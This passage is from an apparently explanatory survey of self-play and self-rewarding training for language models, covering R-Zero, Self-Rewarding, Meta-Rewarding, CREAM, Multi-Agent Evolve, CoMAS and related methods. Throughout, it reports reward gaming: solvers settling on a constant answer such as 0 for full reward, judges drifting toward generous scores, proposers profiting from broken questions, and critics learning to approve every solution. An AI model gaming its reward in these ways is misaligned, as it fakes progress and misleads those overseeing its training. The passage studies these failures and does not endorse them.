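Later experiments show the same behaviour in other models. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base settled on the answer 1. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of problems whose answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. Its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

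He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the process mathematically. Let p be the probability that the solver gives the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

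With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 would become 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, the solver ends up giving it every time. They also tried many training settings, and nearly all led to an early rise and a later fall. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

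R-Zero's published runs stopped after 60 solver steps. When Li and colleagues extended the method to ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, the model's average mathematics score peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 34.6 in the tenth, below the 46.2 they measured for the untrained model. By the end, the majority answer was right on only 2.1% of the valid questions.

### Why voting works at first

A solver can improve even while half of its labels are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. (Chengsong Huang was also the lead author of R-Zero.) Each training step adds up the weight changes from many questions. The changes from correct labels tend to share a direction, while those from unrelated mistakes point in different directions and largely cancel.

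They tested this by measuring the cosine between the expected update from altered rewards and the one from true answers, where 1 again means the same direction. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping about 20% by a shared rule based on response length reduced it to 0.29. Majority-vote rewards gave a cosine of 0.997, so the vote's mistakes behaved like random ones.

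Training on true answers still worked better. Before training, the majority of 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base was right on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% for the model trained by vote and 84.5% for the one trained on true answers. The explanation also depends on the questions being varied and their errors being unrelated. These experiments used an existing collection of problems, while R-Zero's later questions fall into a few recurring types and are probably less varied.

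### Help from outside the loop

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay collapse. Training can stop when accuracy starts to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. The labels can come from the original model, whose votes do not change during training. The solver can train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. This last method conflicts with R-Zero's design, which gives the proposer higher rewards for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

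Li and colleagues instead taught the solver to reject bad questions. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled a set of R-Zero's questions as valid or invalid and supplied answers to the valid ones. The solver trained on this set before self-play and trained again on a small part of it in every round. During self-play, the proposer lost reward when most of the solver's responses labelled a question invalid. It earned nothing for a question that a frozen copy of the base model identified as a repeat.

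With these changes, together called R-Quest, the mathematics average peaked at 51.9 in the tenth round. At least 94.5% of the questions were valid from the fourth round on, but GPT-5.6-Sol made that assessment too, so the figure is not independent of the training. The majority answer was still wrong on almost half of the valid questions in the last round.

R-Few, which Yu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, adds a small amount of human data. It uses either 1% (about 2,300 examples) or 5% (about 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 question-answer pairs from the web. The proposer sees zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and self-made questions, all of middling difficulty. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

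| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, 5% of the human data was enough to match training on all of it, but a gap of 3.6 points remained on the smaller one.

R-Few's human examples also seem to have kept the proposer's questions more varied. Under R-Zero, a measure of how varied the wording was fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety.

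The human examples guided the proposer and also gave the solver reliable answers to learn from. It is unclear how much each effect helped the solver, because Yu and colleagues did not compare R-Few with a model trained only on the same small sample. R-Few still labels its self-made questions by majority vote, so a mistake shared across answers can still become a label.

### Answers that cannot be counted

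Voting works only when separate answers can be identical. If a solver wrote ten essays on the same topic, all ten would differ, so each would get one vote and p would be 0.1. The proposer would then earn 0.2 for every topic, and the filter would reject them all. Huang and colleagues therefore list creative writing and dialogue among the tasks that R-Zero cannot easily handle.

A looser vote could group answers by meaning, as some of the methods that He and colleagues review do. This can group short answers such as "one half" and "50%" together. With essays, though, the largest group would contain the most typical ones. Rewarding those would teach the solver to write what it already writes most often, and an unusual essay would go unrewarded even if it were the best of the ten.

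Plans are similarly hard to check by agreement. Two plans for a day in a city can visit different places in a different order and both be good, so disagreement doesn't mean that either is wrong. Plans that agree can still be bad, as when eight out of ten start at the same museum on a day when it is closed.

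## Self-Rewarding models, judges trained on their own verdicts

Voting cannot pick the best of ten different essays, but a language model can score each one. Before R-Zero, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the solver score its own answers in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and trained it on the resulting preferences. Developers usually train a separate reward model on human preferences and then freeze it, so its quality limits what the solver can learn. Yuan and colleagues hoped that if one model did both jobs, the judge would improve along with the solver.

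### The loop

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They built the judging examples from instructions for which people had ranked several answers. A model wrote a short justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers kept these only if the scores matched the human ranking.

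A separate, fixed model then wrote new instructions, so the proposer did not learn. The solver wrote four answers to each instruction and scored them itself out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It scored each answer three times, and the final score was the average. The highest-scoring answer was labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring rejected, unless they tied. The model then trained on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model answered and judged the next batch.

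Suppose the four answers' average scores are 4.3, 4, 3.7 and 3. DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer to the last, and the middle two go unused. It uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair that scored 4.3 and 4 would count as much as one that scored 4.3 and 3.

Yuan and colleagues tested the model's answers and its judging separately. They tested the answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. To test the judging, they took new instructions with human-ranked answers and counted how often the model ranked a pair of answers as people had.

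| Model | Win rate | Judge's agreement with people | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

In a blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions, the researchers also favoured the later models. The gains were small in mathematics and logical reasoning, which suggests that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

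Most of the judge's improvement came from human data. Its agreement with people rose from 65.1% to 78.7% after training on the judging examples, while two rounds of self-training added only three points. Self-training included no judging examples, so Yuan and colleagues suspect that the judge improved in those rounds because the model got better at following instructions in general. The judging prompt's wording also mattered a great deal. Before training on the judging examples, the model agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs when the prompt used a different five-point scale.

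The answers more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues warn that this may partly explain the higher win rates, since evaluators tend to rate longer answers higher. They ran the loop with only one model and called the results preliminary.

### Judging the judgements

This loop doesn't directly train the model to judge. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was why the gains soon level off. They added a third role, a meta-judge that compares the judge's verdicts, and used the same model for all three roles.

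Llama-3-8B-Instruct was first trained on the judging examples from the earlier work. In each round, it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 instructions and judged every answer eleven times. For each instruction, the method selected the answer whose scores varied most. The model might give an answer 5 points for thoroughness in one verdict and 3 in another for ignoring part of the question. The meta-judge compared these verdicts in pairs and chose the one that applied the scoring criteria more accurately. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce any bias toward the verdict listed first. The method then ranked the verdicts by their wins, much as chess ratings rank players, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the best verdict to the worst.

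Wu and colleagues also tried to stop answers from getting longer. Their method used the shortest of the answers scoring close to the best as the preferred answer, and the longest of those scoring close to the worst as the rejected one. A setting called ρ determined what counted as close. If the best score is 4.8, the worst is 3.8 and ρ is 0.4, any answer scoring at least 4.4 counts as close to the best and any scoring at most 4.2 counts as close to the worst.

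The table compares this method with Self-Rewarding plus the same length control. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2 and are adjusted for answer length.

| Rounds completed | Win rate, Self-Rewarding | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Agreement with people, Self-Rewarding | Agreement with people, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
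| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The length control kept answers at around 2,000 characters, but the researchers had to make it stricter over time, raising ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the fourth.

The judge's agreement with people peaked in the second round and ended about where it began, even as the win rate kept rising. The test used only 190 instructions, so differences of two or three points may be noise. On a separate set of 170 pairs, the final judge agreed with GPT-4's preferences 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the judge trained without a meta-judge.

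The judge also gave higher scores as training went on. Wu and colleagues had successive versions of it score answers from the original model, and the average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. The same model wrote the answers each time, so the increase reflects a change in how the judge scored them.

The meta-judge probably caused much of this. It preferred the verdict that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge therefore learned mainly from examples in which the meta-judge had preferred the more generous verdict. When two verdicts gave the same score, the meta-judge also became more likely to choose the one listed first, with the rate rising from 48% to 88%.

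As scores approached the maximum, good answers became harder to tell apart. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole numbers. Wu and colleagues trained the judging role only in the first two rounds, and they report that the meta-judge's bias toward the verdict presented first hindered further progress. The meta-judge had no outside check, so its biases could pass directly into the judge.

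### How a bias confirms itself

The rising scores are an example of judge drift, a change in a judge's standards during training that doesn't make it more accurate. A frozen judge can be biased, but its bias stays the same. When the judge and solver share weights, each label the judge produces changes how it judges later answers.

Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good answers and picks the longer one 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score lead of 0.20 for the longer answer. The labels favour longer answers 55 to 45, a margin of 0.10. Suppose also that training increases the lead by five times this margin, or 0.50. The factor of five is arbitrary, but it shows how the lead's growth can accelerate.

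| Round | Longer answer's lead | Labels favouring the longer answer | Increase in the lead after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 67% | 1.68 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 92% | 4.16 |

By the third round, the judge's slight preference for longer answers has grown so much that it picks them almost every time, although they were never better. A frozen judge would have picked the longer answer 55% of the time in every round. The solver could still have learned from a frozen judge to write longer answers, but the judge's preference would not have grown.

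The answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment grew longer, which fits this pattern but doesn't prove it, because a fixed preference for length could have had the same effect. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions and used GPT-5 to assess both its answers and its verdicts. In one experiment, they altered some of the labels so that only 72.1% agreed with GPT-5. After the same first update, one copy of the model continued to judge with its changing weights, while another used a frozen judge. By the third round, answer quality had fallen a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one.

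The same feedback can also help. Without the altered labels, the share of the model's verdicts that agreed with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1% over three rounds, and answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B began with 71.8% agreement, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% even though nobody had altered its labels.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with the dot product of two gradients, which *CompassPlay* also uses. Here the gradients are those of the judging error and of the loss used to train the answers. If their product is positive, a small training step on the answers also improves the judge. Wrong labels can turn the answer gradient so far that the product becomes negative, and then the same step makes the judge worse and its next labels less reliable. Zhu and colleagues prove this only for a single step, not for a collapse over many rounds.

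The proposed remedy is to find the part of each update that would change the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers and remove half of it. This kept Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality at 84.4% after three rounds, slightly below where it started. J-Zero, a later method, instead trains the judge on labels that do not depend on its own scores.

### Checking a judge against its earlier self

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, look for unreliable labels by comparing the current model's rankings with those of the model from the previous round. They worked with models of about seven billion parameters, which they found too weak to give useful written scores. Instead, they scored each answer by how much training had raised its probability:

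score = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under the initial model)

The preferred answer is therefore the one that training has already encouraged most, which makes it especially easy for the model to confirm its own mistakes.

For each prompt, the method has the current and previous models rank the same five answers, which make ten pairs. If the models agree on the order of eight pairs, the consistency for that prompt is 0.8. The average over all prompts, C, sets how firmly the model trains on its labels:

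loss = C × (DPO loss for the label) + (1 − C) × (DPO loss for the reversed label)

When C is 1, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. When C is 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model prefers the labelled answer with 80% probability, so training no longer pushes it toward certainty. When C is 0.5, training pushes the model toward no preference between the two answers.

The researchers tested Llama-3 on five benchmarks with known answers, covering science, social reasoning and school mathematics. Average accuracy was 80.2% before self-training. Under plain self-rewarding, which scored answers the same way as CREAM, it peaked at 81.0% after one round and fell to 68.6% after five. With CREAM, it peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five. The weaker Llama-2 fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds of plain self-rewarding but rose to 50.5% with CREAM.

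Measuring consistency seems to have helped. Llama-3 reached 81.3% after two rounds with a fixed, hand-tuned value of C, compared with 83.4% when C was measured.

But two versions of a model can agree on a wrong ranking. After two rounds of CREAM, the current and previous models put 92% of pairs in the same order, yet the model's rankings were right no more than about 70% of the time. In the length example, the judges in the second and third rounds both favour longer answers, so they would often agree on the wrong label. CREAM can reduce the effect of preferences that change from round to round, but it can't detect one that stays the same.

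### Pairs from past and future models

Self-rewarding can also stall because the solver's answers become too similar. Training improves its worst answers along with its best, which leaves smaller differences for the judge to detect. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Llama-3.1-8B, using GPT-4o-mini to score the preferred and rejected answers. Over four rounds of self-rewarding, the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth of its original size. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so its updates shrink as the answers converge. When the answers are close in quality, the judge's biases also have more influence over which one it prefers.

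Their method uses older answers as bad examples and newer ones as good examples. For each instruction, the current model and the original model write seven answers each, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores any of these above the preferred answer, the highest-scoring one replaces it. The current model then trains on the improved pairs, and the method discards the future model.

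On AlpacaEval 2, two rounds of the new method raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 6.0% to 29.4%. Four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used about as much compute, raised it to 19.7%. Adjusted for answer length, the win rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. The new method's advantage was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, which reached 33.7% with it and 32.9% with ordinary self-rewarding.

Most of the improvement came from the older answers. Using them without the future model gave a win rate of 29.1% after four rounds. The original model's answers are a stable point of comparison, and they usually differ enough from the current model's answers for even a mediocre judge to detect the difference.

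The method makes the judge's task easier but does not correct its standards. Better pairs did not remove the need for a better judge, since both methods improved significantly when Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own verdicts with those of AutoJ-13B, a separate judge.

### A model's preference for its own work

Temporal Self-Rewarding asks the current model to compare its own answers with another model's, so a preference for its own work could affect the labels. Zhu and colleagues list self-preference among the biases that earlier studies found in language models acting as judges. This bias does the most harm when someone else's work is better, and humans still do better work on some tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the regular work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Hong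 (2026) tested six models on tasks drawn from that work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

When a model judges only its own answers, a uniform preference for its own work doesn't change their ranking. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, adding half a point to all four scores would leave the same answers ranked best and worst. A preference for the model's most typical style would still matter, because some answers fit that style better than others.

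The uniform preference becomes a problem when the judge compares the model's work with someone else's. Suppose a human answer deserves 4.5 and the model's answer deserves 4.2. If the judge adds half a point to the model's answer, it wins 4.7 to 4.5, and DPO then trains the model to make the better answer less likely.

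## Multi-Agent Evolve, one model in all three roles

Multi-Agent Evolve, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2025, uses a single model as proposer, solver and judge, and updates all three roles together. In Yuan and colleagues' earlier self-rewarding loop, one model answers instructions and scores its own answers, but a separate model with fixed weights writes the instructions. In Language Self-Play, which Kuba and colleagues published in September 2025, one model writes the instructions and answers them, while a separate reward model scores the answers.

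### The game between proposer and solver

Kuba and colleagues treat training as a minimax game, in which one player tries to lower a number that the other tries to raise. The number is the average reward R for the solver's answer a to the proposer's question q:

min over proposers, max over solvers: E[R(q, a)]

Multi-Agent Evolve compares the solver's answers with other answers to the same question, as in GRPO, and compares the proposer's questions with one another. A question's advantage is the average answer score over all questions minus the average for that question, so questions with low-scoring answers get higher advantages. If the solver averages 0.6 on a question about classrooms and 0.2 on a garbled one, the overall average is 0.4. The classroom question then has an advantage of −0.2 and the garbled one +0.2, so training makes garbled questions more likely.

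The proposer can do well in this game by asking a senseless question, because no answer to it can score highly. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes such questions less likely. Kuba and colleagues also discourage them by adding a quality score, given by a frozen copy of the starting model, to both players' rewards. Suppose that all scores run from 0 to 1, and that the classroom question gets a quality score of 0.9 and the garbled one 0.3. The proposer's reward is then −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3 for the classroom question and −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 for the garbled one. The game is no longer zero-sum, since both players now gain from a clear question with a good answer.

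When training began from the original Llama model, leaving out the quality score lowered the trained model's win rate against the original by only half a percentage point, to 40.1%. The score mattered more when self-play began from a model already trained on existing instructions, whose win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. The biggest gain was on a set of open-ended conversational requests, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Results got worse on a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the proposer's questions had become too orderly in style.

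With the quality score, Kuba and colleagues found that they could continue self-play more or less indefinitely. The results still depended on which reward model they used. Much of their early work used one from OpenAssistant, and higher rewards from it did not lead to better benchmark results. Skywork, a newer reward model, was much more reliable. Like the quality rater, the reward model stays frozen throughout training.

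### One step of Multi-Agent Evolve

Chen and colleagues dispense with the outside reward model. They use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, in all three roles.

In each training step, the proposer first writes new questions or makes harder versions of existing ones. The judge scores each question's quality, and the solver attempts it five times to give an estimate of its difficulty. Questions that meet a quality threshold of 0.7 go into a growing pool. The solver then answers questions from the pool, and the judge scores the answers. Next, the judge scores questions and answers from the stored pairs and earns its own reward. Finally, a single update applies the gradients from all three roles to the shared weights.

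Before the update, the method normalizes rewards separately for each role by subtracting the role's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Typical rewards differ between the three roles, so normalizing them together would distort the update. If the judge usually received 1.0 and the solver usually received 0.7, a good answer from the solver could score lower than a routine verdict from the judge.

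In its training phase, the solver gives one answer per question, and the method compares that answer's reward with rewards for answers to other questions. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question. With this method, a mediocre answer to an easy question can get a positive advantage, and a good attempt at a hard question can get a negative one.

### What the judge looks for

The judge writes a short analysis and then gives a score from 1 to 10, which the method converts to a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's instructions define three score bands.

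| Score | Answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Any factual, logical or calculation error, invented references or long repetition | Unsolvable, contradictory, unsafe or too open-ended |
| 4–7 | No errors, but incomplete or unclear | Reasonable, but ambiguous or missing details |
| 8–10 | Correct, complete and concise | Clear, solvable and concise |

Under these rules, a single arithmetic mistake limits an otherwise excellent answer to a score of 3. Kuba and colleagues' quality score had no such rule. However, the rule against open-ended questions excludes most essays and advice, the tasks that most need a judge. The proposer's prompt also rules out subjective writing. Chen and colleagues report that poorly chosen prompts can lead the proposer to write only open-ended writing tasks, and that the model then does worse on most benchmarks.

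The judge therefore works mainly on questions whose right answer nobody has supplied. One of the printed examples shows how hard this can be. The question describes a map with five regions and asks how many colours it takes to give neighbouring regions different colours. The solver cites the four-colour theorem and produces a valid colouring with four colours. But three are enough, because regions 1 and 4 can share a colour, as can regions 2 and 5. A judge that checks only whether neighbours differ might give this answer a 9. The judge has to find the three-colour solution itself to see that the answer deserves at most a 3.

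Questions can be just as hard to judge. One asks for a 15-by-15 grid of integers whose rows, columns and diagonals add up to prime numbers, with several further conditions. The judge could not tell whether a solution existed and gave the question a 4. Another question, which received a high score, asks which salt solution is best for a sore throat if it must have a neutral pH. Two of the four options are salt water with baking soda in slightly different proportions, and the question gives no clear reason to prefer either. Baking soda would also make the solution alkaline.

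### How a broken question can pay

The proposer's reward gives equal weight to quality, difficulty and format:

reward = (quality + (1 − average answer score) + format) / 3

The format score is 1 when the proposer correctly places the question between the required tags. The solver's reward is the average of the judge's score and a format score, so a correctly formatted answer that the judge scores at 0.9 earns 0.95, and one scored at 0.2 earns 0.6.

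The table gives the proposer's reward for four invented questions, all correctly formatted. The last column shows each question's advantage if these four made up the whole batch.

| Question | Quality | Average answer score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and fairly hard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | +0.09 |
| Broken, and the judge misses it | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.90 | +1.59 |
| Broken, and the judge catches it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 | −0.65 |
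| Sound but easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | −1.03 |

The proposer's reward is highest when every answer gets the lowest score, so a broken question that the judge misses brings the largest reward. This assumes that the judge finds fault with the answers but not with the question, which could happen if a contradiction becomes obvious only when someone tries to solve it. Absolute Zero gives no reward for tasks on which every attempt fails, but Multi-Agent Evolve's formula has no such exception.

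When the judge catches the broken question, the question's reward falls by only 0.20, because quality counts for a third of the total. The reward is still higher than that of the sound but easy question. More generally, a broken question with a quality score of 0.3 and an average answer score of 0.1 gets a higher reward than a sound question with a quality score of 0.8 whenever the sound question's average answer score is above 0.6.

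The quality filter therefore provides much of the protection. It keeps the caught question out of the pool, so the solver doesn't train on it and the proposer doesn't base new questions on it. But the filter uses the same quality score as the reward, so the broken question that the judge misses, which scores 0.8, earns the highest reward and also enters the pool.

### What the training achieved

Chen and colleagues tested several versions on 22 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. One version started with only 16 questions, which the model had written itself. Three others started with 967 questions, without answers, from the training sets of 14 benchmarks. These three differed in how often the proposer based a new question on one already in the pool.

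| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.33 |
| Absolute Zero | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 16 self-generated questions | 58.51 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 questions, never used as a basis | 58.18 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 questions, used half the time | 59.87 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, 967 questions, always used | 57.11 |
| Supervised training on the 967 questions and their answers | 53.87 |

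The best version gained 4.54 points over the original model. The existing questions helped only when the proposer used them about half the time. The other two versions that started with existing questions scored lower than the one that started with 16 self-generated questions.

The lead over Absolute Zero is harder to interpret. With 16 starting questions, Multi-Agent Evolve scored 0.79 points higher, but Chen and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 100 steps and list 300 steps for their own method. They report that models trained with their method improved for more than 250 steps, so the extra training could explain some of the difference.

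The gains were also uneven. The best version's accuracy rose from 78.2% to 93.4% on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and from 67.8% to 79.0% on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Its accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.2% on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and from 34.7% to 30.8% on GPQA, which has difficult science questions.

For most benchmarks, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, checked whether an answer matched the known one, which is much easier than the training judge's task. But the grader compares only the text inside the required answer tags. Self-play directly rewards correct use of such tags, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting. All of these results come from a single small model, and Chen and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

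### What happens without each part

To see which parts mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time from the best version.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.87 |
| No format reward | 59.44 |
| No training of the proposer | 57.90 |
| No training of the solver | 57.79 |
| No training of the judge | 57.24 |
| No quality filter | 56.15 |

Removing the quality filter did the most damage, as the reward formula would suggest. Low-quality questions entered the pool, and the proposer wrote further questions based on them. Nearly all the harm appeared on the eight benchmarks that had not supplied any starting questions. On these, the average fell from 44.0 to about 35.5, while on the other 14 it fell only from 69.0 to 67.9. (The printed average for the eight is 33.1, but the overall score of 56.15 implies about 35.5.)

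The result without solver training is more surprising. The model was trained only as proposer and judge, with no reward for answering questions, yet it scored 2.46 points higher than the original. Some of the gain may again come from better use of tags, but the result shows that training in one role can change how the model performs in another.

### Does the judge learn to judge?

The judge's reward depends only on whether a program can read its output, not on whether its score is accurate, although Chen and colleagues describe the three roles as co-evolving, which suggests that the judge improves along with the other two. The judge earns 1 if it gives exactly one score between the required tags, 0.5 if it gives more than one, and 0 otherwise.

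Suppose the judge produces 128 verdicts and only one is unreadable. After normalisation, the unreadable verdict has an advantage of about −11.3, and each of the others has about +0.09. A verdict that correctly identifies a wrong answer gets the same small positive advantage as one that gives the wrong answer full marks. If all 128 verdicts are readable, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from judging.

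The judge can still change, because it shares its weights with the proposer and solver. If the solver gets better at arithmetic, the judge may also get better at noticing arithmetic mistakes. But the change could equally make the judge worse, as Zhu and colleagues found with self-rewarding models. Multi-Agent Evolve also has no penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty might have limited how far the judge's standards could shift.

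The experiment without judge training does not settle whether co-evolution helps. It removed the judge's own reward, but the judge's weights kept changing as the other two roles trained. A proper comparison would use a frozen copy of the original model as the judge.

The experiment without format rewards makes the result even harder to explain. Chen and colleagues describe the format reward as applying to the judge's output as well as the proposer's. If they removed it for every role, the judge had no reward in that experiment either, yet the model scored 59.44 rather than 57.24. Part of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs, which the tables do not report.

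Finding out whether the judge improved would require testing its verdicts on answers already known to be right or wrong. The published benchmarks test only how well the model answers questions. A simpler check is to compare the judge with its earlier self. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a written criterion can stay the same while the way a model applies it shifts during training. It measures this kind of judge drift as

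drift = 1 − correlation between current and initial scores

This measure would miss a uniform rise in scores. Suppose the original judge gives four questions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a later version gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, so the measured drift is zero. The rise would also cancel out in the proposer's advantages, which are normalised. But the quality filter uses a fixed threshold of 0.7, so two of the four questions would now pass instead of one. High measured drift would be ambiguous, because a judge that had become more accurate would also disagree with its earlier scores.

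*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach. It gives the judge its own weights and trains it specifically to tell better answers from worse ones.

### Rewards from a discussion

One advantage of rewarding a judge only for format is that the judge gains nothing by being generous. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, deliberately uses a similar reward to keep its judges neutral. It bases its rewards on discussions among several agents. Instead of a proposer, it uses 2,000 existing tasks in mathematics, coding and science.

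For each task, one agent writes a solution, another looks for mistakes in it, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. The method picks an agent at random for each step, so every agent learns all three jobs. A score of 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism unhelpful, while a score of 1 means that the critic has found a fatal mistake. If the score is t, then

solver's reward = (t − 1) / 2

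critic's reward = (3 − t) / 2

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic's reward rises only when the solver's falls. The scorer receives a reward of 0 for a readable score and −1 for an unreadable one.

Xue and colleagues trained four agents, all starting from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but each with its own weights. When the agents answered alone, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.2 points on each of seven benchmarks. The largest gain came when they worked together through the AutoGen framework, where GSM8K accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4%. But an untrained agent working alone already scored 84.0%, so training recovered only part of the accuracy the agents lost by working together through AutoGen.

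Removing either the critic or the scorer left the agents performing worse than before training. Without critics, the agents judged solutions directly and became steadily stricter. Without a separate scorer, the critics voted on each solution and were rewarded for agreeing with one another. They learned to approve every solution, which gave both solvers and critics nearly the maximum reward.

With all three steps in place, the average reward stayed around 0.5. Xue and colleagues take this as a sign of stable training, but it does not show that the scores were accurate, because a scorer that gave every solution a 2 would also produce an average of 0.5.

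The number of agents also mattered. With one agent, the same weights produced the solution, the criticism and the score, much as in Multi-Agent Evolve. Training one agent lowered average accuracy in two of the four test set-ups, by 0.19 and 0.16 points, whereas training four agents raised it by 2.02 and 1.75. In a separate experiment with two agents, pairing a Qwen model with a Llama model worked better than pairing two Qwen models, perhaps because models from different families share fewer misconceptions.

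## SCOPE, a frozen judge that reads what the solver cannot see

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a document that the solver never sees. The judge writes a rubric from the document and marks the solver's answers against it. In Multi-Agent Evolve, by contrast, the judge and solver are the same model and both see only the question, so the judge has no information that the solver lacks. SCOPE's judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, so its standards can't change while the proposer and solver train. The tasks are long-form questions, summaries, plans and essays, most of which Multi-Agent Evolve's prompts discourage.

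### Documents as answer keys

Earlier methods used documents to make short answers checkable. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question with a short answer taken from the passage. The solver answers without seeing the passage, and a rule compares the two answers.

One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to ask about an alien planet whose moon, 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. To find the distance to the star, the solver has to calculate 374,000 × 1,391,000 / 3,475, which is about 149.7 million km. It then has to pick the closest option, which is the passage's figure of 149.6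 million km.

Training this way raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on eleven benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.9. When Liu, Jin and colleagues ran the earlier methods on the same model, R-Zero reached 39.5 and Absolute Zero 40.7. In a separate comparison, their own method reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. But the rule checks only whether the solver agrees with the proposer, so the answer key is wrong if the proposer misreads the passage. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter computes the answer key.

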